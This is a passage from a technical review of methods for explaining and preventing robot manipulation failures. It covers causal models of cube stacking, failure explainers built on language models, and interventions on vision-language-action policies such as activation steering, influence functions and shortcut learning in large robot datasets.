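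The scores also don't show the direction of the errors. Real stacks began to fail at drop heights of around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than in simulation. In the worked example, the search recommended a height between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, which may not be low enough on a real robot. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did not measure how often following an explanation would have turned a real failure into a success.

### What the method takes for granted

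The search can only return differences in the variables people chose. If the gripper twisted the cube as it let go, the explanation would still be about offset or height. The published search also does not check whether the failed setting was itself likely to succeed. If someone bumped the table and toppled a well-placed cube, the search would return a neighbouring setting that was also likely to succeed, and the robot would present an irrelevant difference as the reason.

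The method assumes that the causal graph is correct, or that someone has corrected it by hand. In the ball task, the algorithm found four links between the container's type, height, width and curvature but couldn't determine their directions, so the researchers chose all four themselves. Randomisation doesn't help here, because the simulator scaled the whole container by a single factor, which the graph leaves out, and never set height and width separately. A change in height alone may therefore describe a container that was never in the data.

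The width of the intervals also affects the results. Drops from 4.6 and 5.9 cm get the same prediction because they fall in the same interval, and the search treats lowering the cube by half a centimetre as equal to moving it sideways by nearly a centimetre. Finer intervals would need more simulations.

### Preventing failures and tracing them to earlier actions

The same model can predict failures. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), the robot looks up the predicted success of a planned action and, if it is below the threshold, uses the search to find a better setting. It then aims for the middle of each corrected interval.

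They trained one model on 40,000 simulated single stacks and another on 800,000 simulated attempts to stack three cubes on a base, then tested each on 40,000 new simulated attempts:

| Task and model | Failures without correction | Failures with correction | Share of failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 74% | 1.9% | 97% |
| Three cubes, single-stack model for each cube | 81% | 18% | 78% |
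| Three cubes, one model of the whole tower | 81% | 20% | 75% |

The single-stack model in the middle row was a separate one, trained on 40,000 first stacks from the tower data.

The models prevented most failures partly by correcting many attempts that would have succeeded anyway. The single-stack model in the top row predicted failure for 42% of the attempts that would have succeeded, and the tower model did so for 91%. The tower model's predictions were 82.4% accurate, but always predicting failure would have been 80.9% accurate. False alarms do little harm when a correction means moving the gripper by a centimetre. However, a robot that can measure its offset well enough to use the model could also just centre every cube and release it from low down, and the researchers did not compare their method with that rule.

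Unlike the single-stack model, the tower model can trace a collapse to an earlier action. In one example, the first cube was 2 cm off-centre, and on a real robot the tower fell once after the second cube and twice after the third. In a second example, each cube was 1 cm off the centre of the one below, and the tower fell at the third cube in all three attempts. The single-stack model identified no error in any of these placements. The tower model's recommended correction in both examples was to move the first cube, and all six corrected attempts succeeded.

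Mechanics supports this choice in the second example. With offsets d₁, d₂ and d₃, the centre of mass of the three upper cubes lies d₁ + ⅔d₂ + ⅓d₃ from the centre of the base. Here that distance is 2 cm, and the edge of the base is 2.5 cm from its centre. Moving the first cube back by 1 cm shifts the centre of mass by the same distance, because the two cubes above move with it, whereas moving the third cube back by 1 cm shifts it by only a third as much.

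The follow-up also shows that a learned graph can change with the range of the training data. When the researchers drew most drop heights from a lower range, the arrow from drop height to success disappeared from the graph for the towers. The physics had not changed, but a robot with this model could never explain that a cube fell because it was dropped from too high.

### Testing one variable at a time

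Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Pouring*, use a formal definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused one particular event. They simulated 6,000 attempts by an arm to pour marbles into containers of different sizes. In their analysis, the width of the container's rim caused a spill if, with everything outside the path from rim to spill held at its observed values, the actual width makes a spill more likely than some alternative width:

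P(spill | do(W = w, X = x)) > P(spill | do(W = w, X = x′))

Here X is the variable under test, x its actual value, x′ the alternative, and W the variables off the path. The inequality must also hold when any variables between X and the spill are fixed at their observed values on the left-hand side. To choose a correction, the system finds the alternatives whose predicted chance of a spill is below a threshold, such as 10%, and picks the one closest to the actual value.

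This avoids dividing the settings into intervals, and a person can ask about the variable that is easiest to change. But the method changes only one variable, so if a bottle is too small and its neck too narrow, widening the neck won't prevent the spill. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's search could find the pair of changes.

*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) diagnoses plans that a safety check rejects before the robot moves. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to choose where to stand and which arm to use to carry a milk carton. When the check rejects a plan, the system identifies one parameter as the primary cause and moves it to a more promising range. Across 5,000 tasks, this reduced the number of failed attempts from 97 to 87 when the robot's planning model was good, and from 4,280 to 2,674 when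 the researchers deliberately degraded the model.

It is doubtful whether the diagnosis is causal. The system selects the parameter whose value has the least probability near it under what the paper calls an interventional distribution. By the paper's own formulas, that probability only reflects how common nearby values were in the 1,742 successful runs used for training. The system could therefore select a rare but harmless position as the primary cause. The retry doesn't test the diagnosis either, because the system also redraws all the other parameters. The paper compares this method with blind resampling, so the result shows that steering towards familiar values helps, whether or not the selected parameter caused the failure.

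### Explanations from language models

All these methods need a list of variables and a new model for each task. Language models can explain failures in unfamiliar tasks without either. REFLECT (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts a robot's camera images, sound and joint readings into a written log, then queries GPT-4 about it. GPT-4 checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. For the first subgoal that failed, it uses the earlier log entries to explain what went wrong. If every subgoal succeeded, it looks for an error in the plan.

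Liu and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. In simulation, a language model also used the explanation to plan a recovery.

| Failures | Correct explanations | Recovered with explanation | Recovered without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, execution | 88.4% | 79.1% | 41.9% |
| Simulated, planning | 84.2% | 80.7% | 56.1% |
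| Real, execution | 68.8% | – | – |
| Real, planning | 78.6% | – | – |

The explanations helped the planner. When a cup was blocking a coffee machine, the planner moved the cup first if it had the explanation, but repeated the original plan if it didn't. However, a successful recovery doesn't always confirm the stated cause, because picking up a dropped pot works whatever made the robot drop it. The simulated tests also gave REFLECT perfect object detection, which probably accounts for some of the gap between simulated and real results.

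In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) instead trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to explain failures directly. They took successful simulated demonstrations and spoiled each one in a known way, for example by rotating the gripper wrongly or loosening its grip. This gave 49,000 questions and answers about images. The training labels rest on an intervention, since each demonstration worked until the researchers changed that one thing.

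Duan and colleagues did not check the model's answers this way. They scored them by similarity to a reference answer, using word overlap, text embeddings and another language model as a judge. Word overlap can give a high score to an answer that names the wrong cause. If the reference is "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle" and the model answers "pitch" instead of "roll", eight of the nine words match, but the robot would correct the wrong rotation.

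On the real failures from REFLECT's dataset, AHA classified steps as successful or failed with 64.3% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for GPT-4o. The language-model judge scored AHA's explanations 0.465 out of 1 and GPT-4o's 0.438. These differences are small, but AHA's feedback raised success across three robot systems by an average of 21.4% over GPT-4 models. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the types of failure in its training data.

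Later systems mostly expanded the training data or added corrections:

- Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, generated 36,000 examples by spoiling successful simulated and real demonstrations. Adding their model to an existing robot system raised its success rate.
- *FailSafe* (2025) pairs each generated failure with a movement that the robot can carry out to recover.
- Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, collected 5,202 real attempts and wrote 58,128 questions about them. Their model helped a VLA recover from failures on a real robot.
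- Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, trained a model, ARMOR, that revises its own answers over several rounds. It improved on earlier approaches by up to 30% in detecting failures and up to 100% in explaining them, as scored by a language model.

Independent tests are less encouraging. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The detectors only had to say whether the robot had succeeded. The best one had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Models trained further on robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to their training data. When the images were ambiguous,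 the detectors tended to report success.

Identifying the type of failure is even harder than detecting one. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robots in chemistry laboratories, four open general-purpose models detected failures with 47% to 60% accuracy and classified them with 31% to 42% accuracy.

Human labels are more consistent. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently assigned 30 failed episodes to planning, navigation or manipulation, and agreed unanimously on 13 of the 15 episodes in the manipulation category. But three people watching the same recording can all make the same mistake. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading the finished record of a software agent's run isn't enough to tell whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. For instance, an earlier study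 found that verification errors, one of its categories of failure, were also common in successful runs.

### Checking a stated cause by replaying the failure

In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested counterfactuals in a simulated task where one robot hand turns a spring-loaded key while the other pushes a door. The door opens only if the push exceeds a hidden force threshold while the key is turned. Because every attempt can be replayed exactly, the researchers could change one thing and see whether the door opened.

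Of 758 attempts to open the door, 386 failed although both hands had done their basic movements. In 133 of these failures the hands acted at different times, in 134 the push was too weak, and in 119 both problems occurred. Correcting only the timing opened the door in 3 of those 119, and correcting only the force opened it in none. In a replay with the timing corrected and the required force lowered, the door opened in all 119. For these failures, the explanation that the left hand was late could be true but would almost never be enough to fix the problem.

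Bonin and colleagues compared several ways to choose a repair, allowing up to two attempts per failure. In these tests, the robot pushed harder while the requirement stayed the same, and pushing harder was not always enough.

| Repair policy | Repaired at first attempt | Repaired within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a single cause | 206 | 211 |
| Try one correction, then both | 200 | 297 |
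| Use the true cause | 289 | 297 |
| Apply both corrections at once | 297 | 297 |

Within two attempts, trying one correction and then both worked as well as knowing the true cause. This is useful because the true cause was sometimes undetectable. When the hand with the key was late, the robot couldn't determine from its sensors whether the push had also been too weak, because it had no way to tell how much force the door needed. Diagnosis wasn't necessary to open the door, as the last row shows. Its benefit was fewer unnecessary hard pushes, with 323 instead of 386 for the policy in the second row.

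The researchers also asked Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, which hand was late. Its score was how often it ranked an attempt with that hand late above one where the push was too weak, so 0.5 is chance. The score varied with the wording of the question, from 0.47 to 0.98 for the hand with the key and from 0.37 to 0.97 for the other. A simple classifier could read the answer from the model's internal activity with a score of at least 0.98, so the information was in the model even when its answers didn't reflect it. When the model was first shown a successful attempt on the same door, its median scores for the two hands rose from 0.50 to 0.97 and from 0.60 to 0.79.

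These results come from scripted movements in a simulator. When a robot uses a learned policy, explaining a failure also requires finding the fault inside the network, which *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) lists as an open research task.

### Whether explanations help people fix failures

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did not test their explanations on users. The most relevant evidence comes from *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), in which participants watched recordings of a simulated robot that had stopped while fetching an object in a kitchen. They had to identify the cause and suggest a solution, first for six failures without help, then for twelve more with either one of four kinds of explanation or none.

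The simplest explanation was that the robot couldn't find the object. Other versions added the reason (the object was hidden from view), the last step the robot had completed, or both. Among the 70 participants in the analysis, those who received the reason improved more at identifying causes than those who received only the failed action or no explanation. They also improved more at finding solutions than those who received no explanation. The version with both additions gave the best results overall and was most useful for faults in the robot's software or hardware, which people can't see in a video.

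In a second study, with 41 participants, the explanations were generated by a neural network trained on simulated kitchen failures and tested in an office setting. These explanations significantly improved people's ability to identify causes. Their effect on finding solutions fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), while hand-written explanations had a significant effect (p = 0.038). Das and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are equally effective, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

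Participants in both studies had to name a solution but not carry it out, and the explanations that included a reason largely revealed the cause. The studies are therefore good evidence that people can use a correct explanation, but they don't show what happens when the explanation is wrong. This matters because the ten networks that Das and colleagues trained produced the right explanation 82% of the time on average. Training them also required a label for the cause of every failure, whereas Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method needs only a record of whether each attempt succeeded.

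An online study in *REX* (2024) measured trust and satisfaction instead. It compared a robot that did nothing after a failure with robots that repaired the problem and explained what they had done. Participants found inaction frustrating, and in about a quarter of the responses about the other robots, they said the explanation gave useful background to the repair. Because those robots both repaired and explained, the comparison can't separate the value of the explanation from that of the repair.

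Two 2023 papers describe experiments in which people work with a physical robot and resolve its failures themselves. In *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues had people and a robot fill a shelf together and hand objects to each other when the robot failed. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* used four rounds of a similar task to test whether the robot should keep its explanations equally detailed as people gain experience with the same failures.

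## Testing what a learned policy responds to

Suppose a robot drops a cube from 5 cm above another, and the cube falls off. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method can explain that the cube fell because it was released too high. That would be true even if the height had been chosen at random, as it was in their simulations, so it doesn't explain why a learned policy chose 5 cm. The policy may have copied careless demonstrations, or it may release cubes from higher up whenever the lower one is red. An engineer would need better demonstrations in the first case and more varied colours in the second.

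Finding out what a learned policy responds to requires intervening on the policy. An engineer can change the policy's inputs, alter the activity inside its network, or estimate how the policy would differ if a particular demonstration were left out of its training data. The engineer can also run a network twice on the same recorded image, with the same random numbers and one thing changed. Because both outputs are observed, this comparison requires no untestable assumption, unlike a counterfactual about the physical world.

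### Changing the input

The effect of changing one part of the input from x to x′, while the rest (s) stays the same, is:

effect = π(x′, s) − π(x, s)

Here π is the policy, and x could be an object's position, the instruction or the image from one camera. If the policy releases a cube 5 cm above a red cube and 2 cm above a grey one in an otherwise identical image, the effect of changing red to grey on the release height is −3 cm.

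D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, average the size of this effect over a stretch of a demonstration and call the result action drift:

d = (1/T) Σₜ ‖N(π(altered inputₜ)) − N(π(original inputₜ))‖

T is the number of time steps, and N puts the parts of the action, such as different joint angles, on a common scale. The alterations leave the correct action unchanged, so a policy that responded only to the task would have zero drift. A policy that makes the same mistake for both images also has zero drift, so drift does not measure error.

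The researchers tested two policies in simulation, with 100 runs per condition. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Original scene | Table and background changed | Lighting changed | Objects added | Surface under the objects changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube between two arms | 96% | 9% | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Stack two cubes | 90% | 71% | 57% | 0% | 41% |

Changing the background hurt performance most in one task and adding objects hurt it most in the other, so each policy needs its own test. Drift correlated with failure in both tasks, and computing it requires no trial runs, so an engineer can use it to decide which changes to investigate.

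The result depends on the replacement and on the scene. An orange cube might leave the release height at 5 cm even though a grey one lowers it, and a cue such as the bowl beside the cup can matter in some scenes but not in others. Masking part of an image can also make the result hard to interpret. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that masking one cell of a grid over the workspace reduced a policy's success at passing a cube between two arms from 100% to 10%. The policy may have needed what was under the mask, or the mask may have disrupted it because no training image looked like the masked one. Masking an equally large patch of empty table would help to separate these explanations.

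An engineer can also start from an action and search for an input that would produce it. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) does this for a wheeled robot with a laser scanner, for example by looking for obstacles that would make it reverse. If obstacles behind the robot were enough to make it reverse, the policy might be unreliable. The researchers also placed real obstacles near the robot. They warn that an action at one step may not predict what the robot does afterwards.

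Testing a single action can show that a policy responds to a cue at that moment, but not whether the response affects the outcome of the task. If an altered image shifts the gripper by 1 cm, the policy may correct the error at the next step, or the error may compound, as in behaviour cloning. Only repeated runs of the whole task can show which happens and whether it changes the outcome.

### Two cues that can replace each other

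Suppose that in every demonstration with a high release, the lower cube was red and stood on a blue mat. In this invented example, the policy has learned to release high if it sees either cue:

| Lower cube | Mat | Release height |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | 5 cm |
| Grey | Blue | 5 cm |
| Red | None | 5 cm |
| Grey | None | 2 cm |

Changing only the cube or removing only the mat from the original scene has no effect, but doing both lowers the release by 3 cm. Testing one change at a time misses this joint effect, which is also why CREST missed the two interchangeable walls.

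Starting from a grey cube without a mat and adding one cue at a time would reveal both cues. This test would miss them in a policy that releases high only when both are present, but removing one cue at a time would reveal them, so both tests are useful. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations of ten cues for a single action, but a robot can't try them all in full tasks. An effect in any of these tests shows that the policy responds to the cue in that scene, but finding no effect from a single change doesn't show that the policy ignores the cue.

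Saliency maps have the same weakness. They typically colour each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the output. In the example, making the cube slightly less red would leave the height at 5 cm, so the map would show nothing at either cue.

Attention maps are unreliable too, because later layers may discard information from the regions a network attends to. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, attended to the relevant regions but often failed to respond when fine details of the task's meaning changed. A policy could therefore attend to a cup and still reach for it whatever the instruction. An attention map can suggest which part of the input to test, but testing it requires changing that part and observing whether the policy's actions change.

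### Setting the instruction against the scene

Grant and colleagues tested how much VLAs depend on instructions by leaving them blank in the LIBERO simulator. In scenes that didn't make the task clear, π0.5's success fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. In scenes where the objects made it clearer, success fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell from 98% to 12% in the first kind of scene but only from 100% to 96% in the second. When the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs, so adding "do not" to an instruction won't reliably stop a robot that uses this model.

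A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the networks' late layers with over 99% accuracy. So the information was present but didn't reliably affect the output, as with Qwen3-VL's answers about which hand was late.

A blank instruction may also disrupt a policy because it is unfamiliar. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using only familiar instructions and camera views. It trains a VLA on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle, then pairs the instruction for one task with the view from the other. In a similar test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026), the baseline policy never completed the instructed task and often performed the task it had learned with that camera view.

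Gerigk and colleagues compare the two influences without running the robot:

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

S_L is how far swapping only the instruction moves the network's final representation along the line between the two tasks. S_V is how far swapping only the view moves it. If these distances are 1 and 4, the language share is 0.2. Because the share is a ratio, two equal influences give 0.5 whether they are strong or negligible.

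A related measure is whether the representation for a crossed pair lies closer to the instructed task or to the task that belongs to the view. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task. An engineer can use it to screen models for this fault, but only if someone has already guessed which cue might mislead the models.

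### Blocking routes through the network

A VLA such as π0.5 first encodes the images and text together, then generates actions from that encoding. Shi and colleagues blocked one or more of the routes that information takes through these steps at a time. The table shows π0.5's success rates on two sets of LIBERO tasks, each measured over 200 runs.

| Blocked route | Long tasks | Tasks with different goals |
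|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| From text to actions | 39.0% | 96.5% |
| From images to actions | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Between images and text | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Between images and text, and from text to actions | 71.5% | 10.5% |

Grant and colleagues' blank instructions reduced success to 5.8% on tasks with different goals, so the second row doesn't show that instructions are irrelevant in such tasks. The two results would be consistent if the instruction influences the encoding of the images and reaches the policy that way. The fourth row supports this explanation, since success collapsed when images and text couldn't interact. Blocking a route therefore shows only whether the policy needs that route, because the input can still affect the policy through another one.

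In the long tasks, blocking only the exchange between images and text did much more harm than blocking a second route as well. The policy succeeded in 71.5% of runs with both blocked, so the tasks can't require that exchange. A plausible explanation is that text encoded without the images disrupted the part that generates actions, which did better when it had no access to the text. A drop to zero can therefore reflect an unfamiliar internal state instead of missing information.

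### Altering features

Researchers can also change the numbers inside a network, called activations, and see how the robot's behaviour changes. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons whose output favours words such as "fast" or "slow", then held a group of them at a fixed value while the model ran. On ten long simulated tasks, OpenVLA moved the gripper 27.7% farther on average when the "fast" neurons were held fixed than when the "slow" ones were.

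On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a related model, activating "low" neurons lowered the arm's path. Activating "high" or random neurons made little difference. In the speed test on this arm, activating "slow" neurons reduced the predicted movements. However, the robot executed only the unaltered actions, so the test doesn't show how it would behave if it acted on the altered predictions.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from behaviour instead of words. They fit a linear formula, ŷ = w·h + b, that predicts a feature of the robot's behaviour from the activations h. If the prediction is below a desired minimum m, they add the smallest change that raises it to m:

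u = (m − ŷ) w / ‖w‖²

For example, suppose w is (3, 4) and the predicted lift is 10 cm below the minimum. The change is then 10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (1.2, 1.6), which raises the prediction by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10 cm. The formula guarantees the new prediction but not the robot's behaviour, so the researchers measured the behaviour of π0.5 in 100 simulated runs with a wine bottle and 50 real runs of each other task:

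| Preferred choice | Unaltered | Reworded instruction | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana over a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl over a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These large effects show that changing the activations in this direction is enough to change the choice, but they don't show that the policy normally makes the choice this way. On the same tasks, Häon and colleagues' method raised the choice of the glass bowl to 94% but reduced grasps at the base of the bottle to 3%. They warn that neurons associated with a word can have different effects in different models and tasks.

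Switching a feature off tests whether the policy depends on it. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the policy's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They select features whose activity changes at recurring events, such as a grasp, and switch them off one at a time. In OpenVLA's last layer, this reduced the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off random features gave 68.7%.

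In π0.5, switching off single features in the vision-language part of the network lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. Doing so in the part that generates actions lowered it from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%, though switching off random features also lowered it somewhat in places.

Removing features selected for one task also harmed other tasks nearly as much. A feature that becomes active during a grasp therefore isn't necessarily specific to grasping, and if removing it does harm, an engineer can conclude only that the policy needs it for something. If removing a feature has no effect, the policy may still use the information it carries. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, possibly because several features carry the same information, like the red cube and the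 blue mat.

A policy's behaviour can also change without affecting its success rate. Jin and colleagues strengthened two features in π0.5 by a factor of 1.5, each in a different task. The robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and still succeeded in every trial. One of these features came from a random sample, not from the search for relevant features. On a real robot, weakening selected features moved the arm farther from the coloured chips it had been told to approach, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached.

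### Replaying activations from another task

Grant and colleagues replaced whole sets of activations. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then copied them into the last two layers of its action-generating part while it attempted another. In simulation, its actions followed the recorded task more closely than the current one in 99.6% of comparisons, excluding near ties. The figure was only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, so the effect varies among VLAs.

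On a real robot arm, replaying the activations recorded during a task made the robot perform that task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size produced the recorded task in one of 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, even if that meant closing on nothing.

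Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs fail after small changes in object position because they repeat movements tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment is good evidence that the last layers represent where to move, not a general goal such as "pick up the block", but it doesn't show that the policy ignores where objects are. Any policy has to turn what it sees into coordinates before it can move, and the replayed activations came from images with the object in its old place. Without the replay, the same policy went to the object's new position.

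### Tracing behaviour to demonstrations

None of these tests shows which demonstrations caused the policy's behaviour. An engineer could leave out each demonstration in turn, retrain the policy and compare the results, but hundreds of demonstrations would require hundreds of training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out a demonstration without retraining.

Suppose a policy always releases the cube at the average height from ten demonstrations. Nine people released it at 2 cm and one at 7 cm, so the policy uses 2.5 cm. Training minimises the average of ½(θ − hᵢ)², where θ is the policy's height and hᵢ is the height in demonstration i. Giving the 7 cm demonstration slightly more weight would raise θ at a rate of 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 cm per unit of weight. Leaving it out removes a weight of 1/10, so the estimated change is −0.45 cm. Retraining without it would lower the height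 by 0.5 cm, slightly more than estimated.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, extend this from single predictions to the success of a whole task:

1. Run the trained policy and score each run R = 1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in a run, estimate how much extra weight on each step of a demonstration would raise the action's log-probability. Call this ψ.
3. Add up ψ over all pairs of steps, multiply the sum by R, divide by the length of the run, and average over runs. The result, Ψ, is the demonstration's influence.

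With n demonstrations, leaving out one whose influence is Ψ should change the average score by about −Ψ/n. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely has a negative influence, so removing it should raise the score.

In one test, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The demonstrators slid the bin into position two-thirds of the time and lifted it the rest of the time. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, and the policy, which always slid the bin, failed every time. After they retrained the policy on data chosen with CUPID, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

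In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement was more common with one background colour, and the policy often pulled sideways because the background was white. Choosing the data with CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%. Each figure comes from 25 runs, but the gains are large. Retraining is an intervention on the data, so the gains are good evidence that the selection as a whole was better.

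CUPID's estimates are weaker evidence about any single demonstration because they ignore interactions between demonstrations. If two demonstrations teach the same mistake, leaving out either one may change little. The estimates also apply only to the conditions of the trial runs. With the bin's original weight distribution, the sliding demonstrations might have helped.

An engineer can use the ranking to decide which recordings to inspect or remove, but the ranking doesn't show what is wrong with them. In the bookshelf test, the researchers knew about the background because they had arranged it. Someone without that knowledge could look for what the most harmful recordings have in common, then change that feature in the policy's input and see whether the action changes.

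## Misleading cues in vision-language-action models

A policy that learns from a few dozen demonstrations can easily come to rely on a background colour. VLAs learn from far more data, so such coincidences might cancel out. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Many academic VLAs learn from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions.

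Even so, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that three policies trained on this collection could ignore their instructions. They tested the policies in SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates scenes from two of the collection's sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, all three policies consistently reached for a Coke can, a task that occurs only in RT-1. The test doesn't identify the cue, which could have been the table, the camera angle or the robot's own arm.

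Pretraining on a large dataset also doesn't stop a policy from learning coincidences in the small dataset used to adapt it to a new robot. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 40 demonstrations with a real arm. In 20 of them, filmed by a camera on the left, the arm put a tissue bag on a plate. In the other 20, filmed from the right, it moved a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table. When the researchers paired an instruction with the other camera's view, the policy often moved the bag that the arm had moved in the demonstrations filmed from that view.

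### Many small datasets in one

Xing and colleagues attribute misleading cues to the limited variety within each Open X-Embodiment sub-dataset and the limited overlap between sub-datasets. They examined 27 sub-datasets used to train several VLAs. Most contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. The images also form separate clusters, because each laboratory has its own room, cameras and robot. A policy can therefore use the background to identify the laboratory and narrow down the task.

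Training does little to discourage a model from ignoring the instruction when the image largely reveals it. *APT* (2026) proves that if the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most ε. For example, if the scene shows with 99% certainty which of two instructions applies, ε is only 0.08 bits.

Xing and colleagues also derive a formula for how strongly a relevant factor u, such as the instruction, depends on an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint. They assume two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of either factor, with u and v independent within each. Either factor then reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, so the two share exactly one bit of information, I(u, v) = 1. The entropy H(u) is one bit plus the average entropy of u within the sub-datasets, and likewise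 for v. Dividing the shared information by the average of the two entropies gives:

dependence = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. If each factor has two equally likely values in each sub-dataset, each entropy is one bit, so C is 4 and the dependence is 0.5. With eight equally likely values, each entropy is three bits, so C is 12 and the dependence is 0.25.

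The shared information is one bit in both cases, so variety weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. With eight tasks per sub-dataset, the viewpoint narrows sixteen tasks to eight, and the policy needs the instruction to choose among those. If only the viewpoint varies, with one task and eight viewpoints per sub-dataset, the dependence is 0.4, but the viewpoint still determines the task completely.

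A second formula covers sub-datasets that overlap:

dependence ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − overlap)

The overlap adds up how often each sub-dataset uses values that the other also contains, and its maximum is 4. The upper bound on dependence based on this overlap is wrong in general, because it ignores whether the sub-datasets use the shared values equally often. Suppose two laboratories both film cups and bowls from the left and the right. The first films cups in 90% of its recordings and, independently, uses the left camera in 90%. For the second, both figures are 10%. The overlap is 4, so the bound is zero. But in the pooled data, 82% of left views show a cup, and the true dependence is 0.32. Laboratories that pool their data therefore need to use the objects and viewpoints they share in similar proportions.

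### Adding data that connects the views

In the two-bag experiment, Xing and colleagues tried two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The other used an image-generation model to show each demonstration from the other camera's position. People watched the test runs and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the camera view, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

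| Fine-tuning data | Average shortcut score | Success with views swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one view each | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object in both views | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the policy still never saw the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. Each view now came with two instructions, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose between the two tasks. If half of the recordings from each camera show the third object, the dependence falls from 1 to 0.4. A policy can apparently give up the shortcut without the dependence reaching zero, though the test was small, with ten trials per condition.

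The researchers varied the data more systematically in the LIBERO simulator. They trained π0, the smaller VLA MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction, on two groups of tasks, each shown from a separate range of viewpoints. They then tested each group's tasks from the other group's viewpoints. Widening the ranges, or moving them closer together, raised all three policies' success rates from zero. Part of this gain may have come from training on views nearer to the test views. More object positions and instructions per group helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy.

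Adding viewpoints made MiniVLA perform worse when each viewpoint identified a single task. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own, the model's success on swapped views fell to zero.

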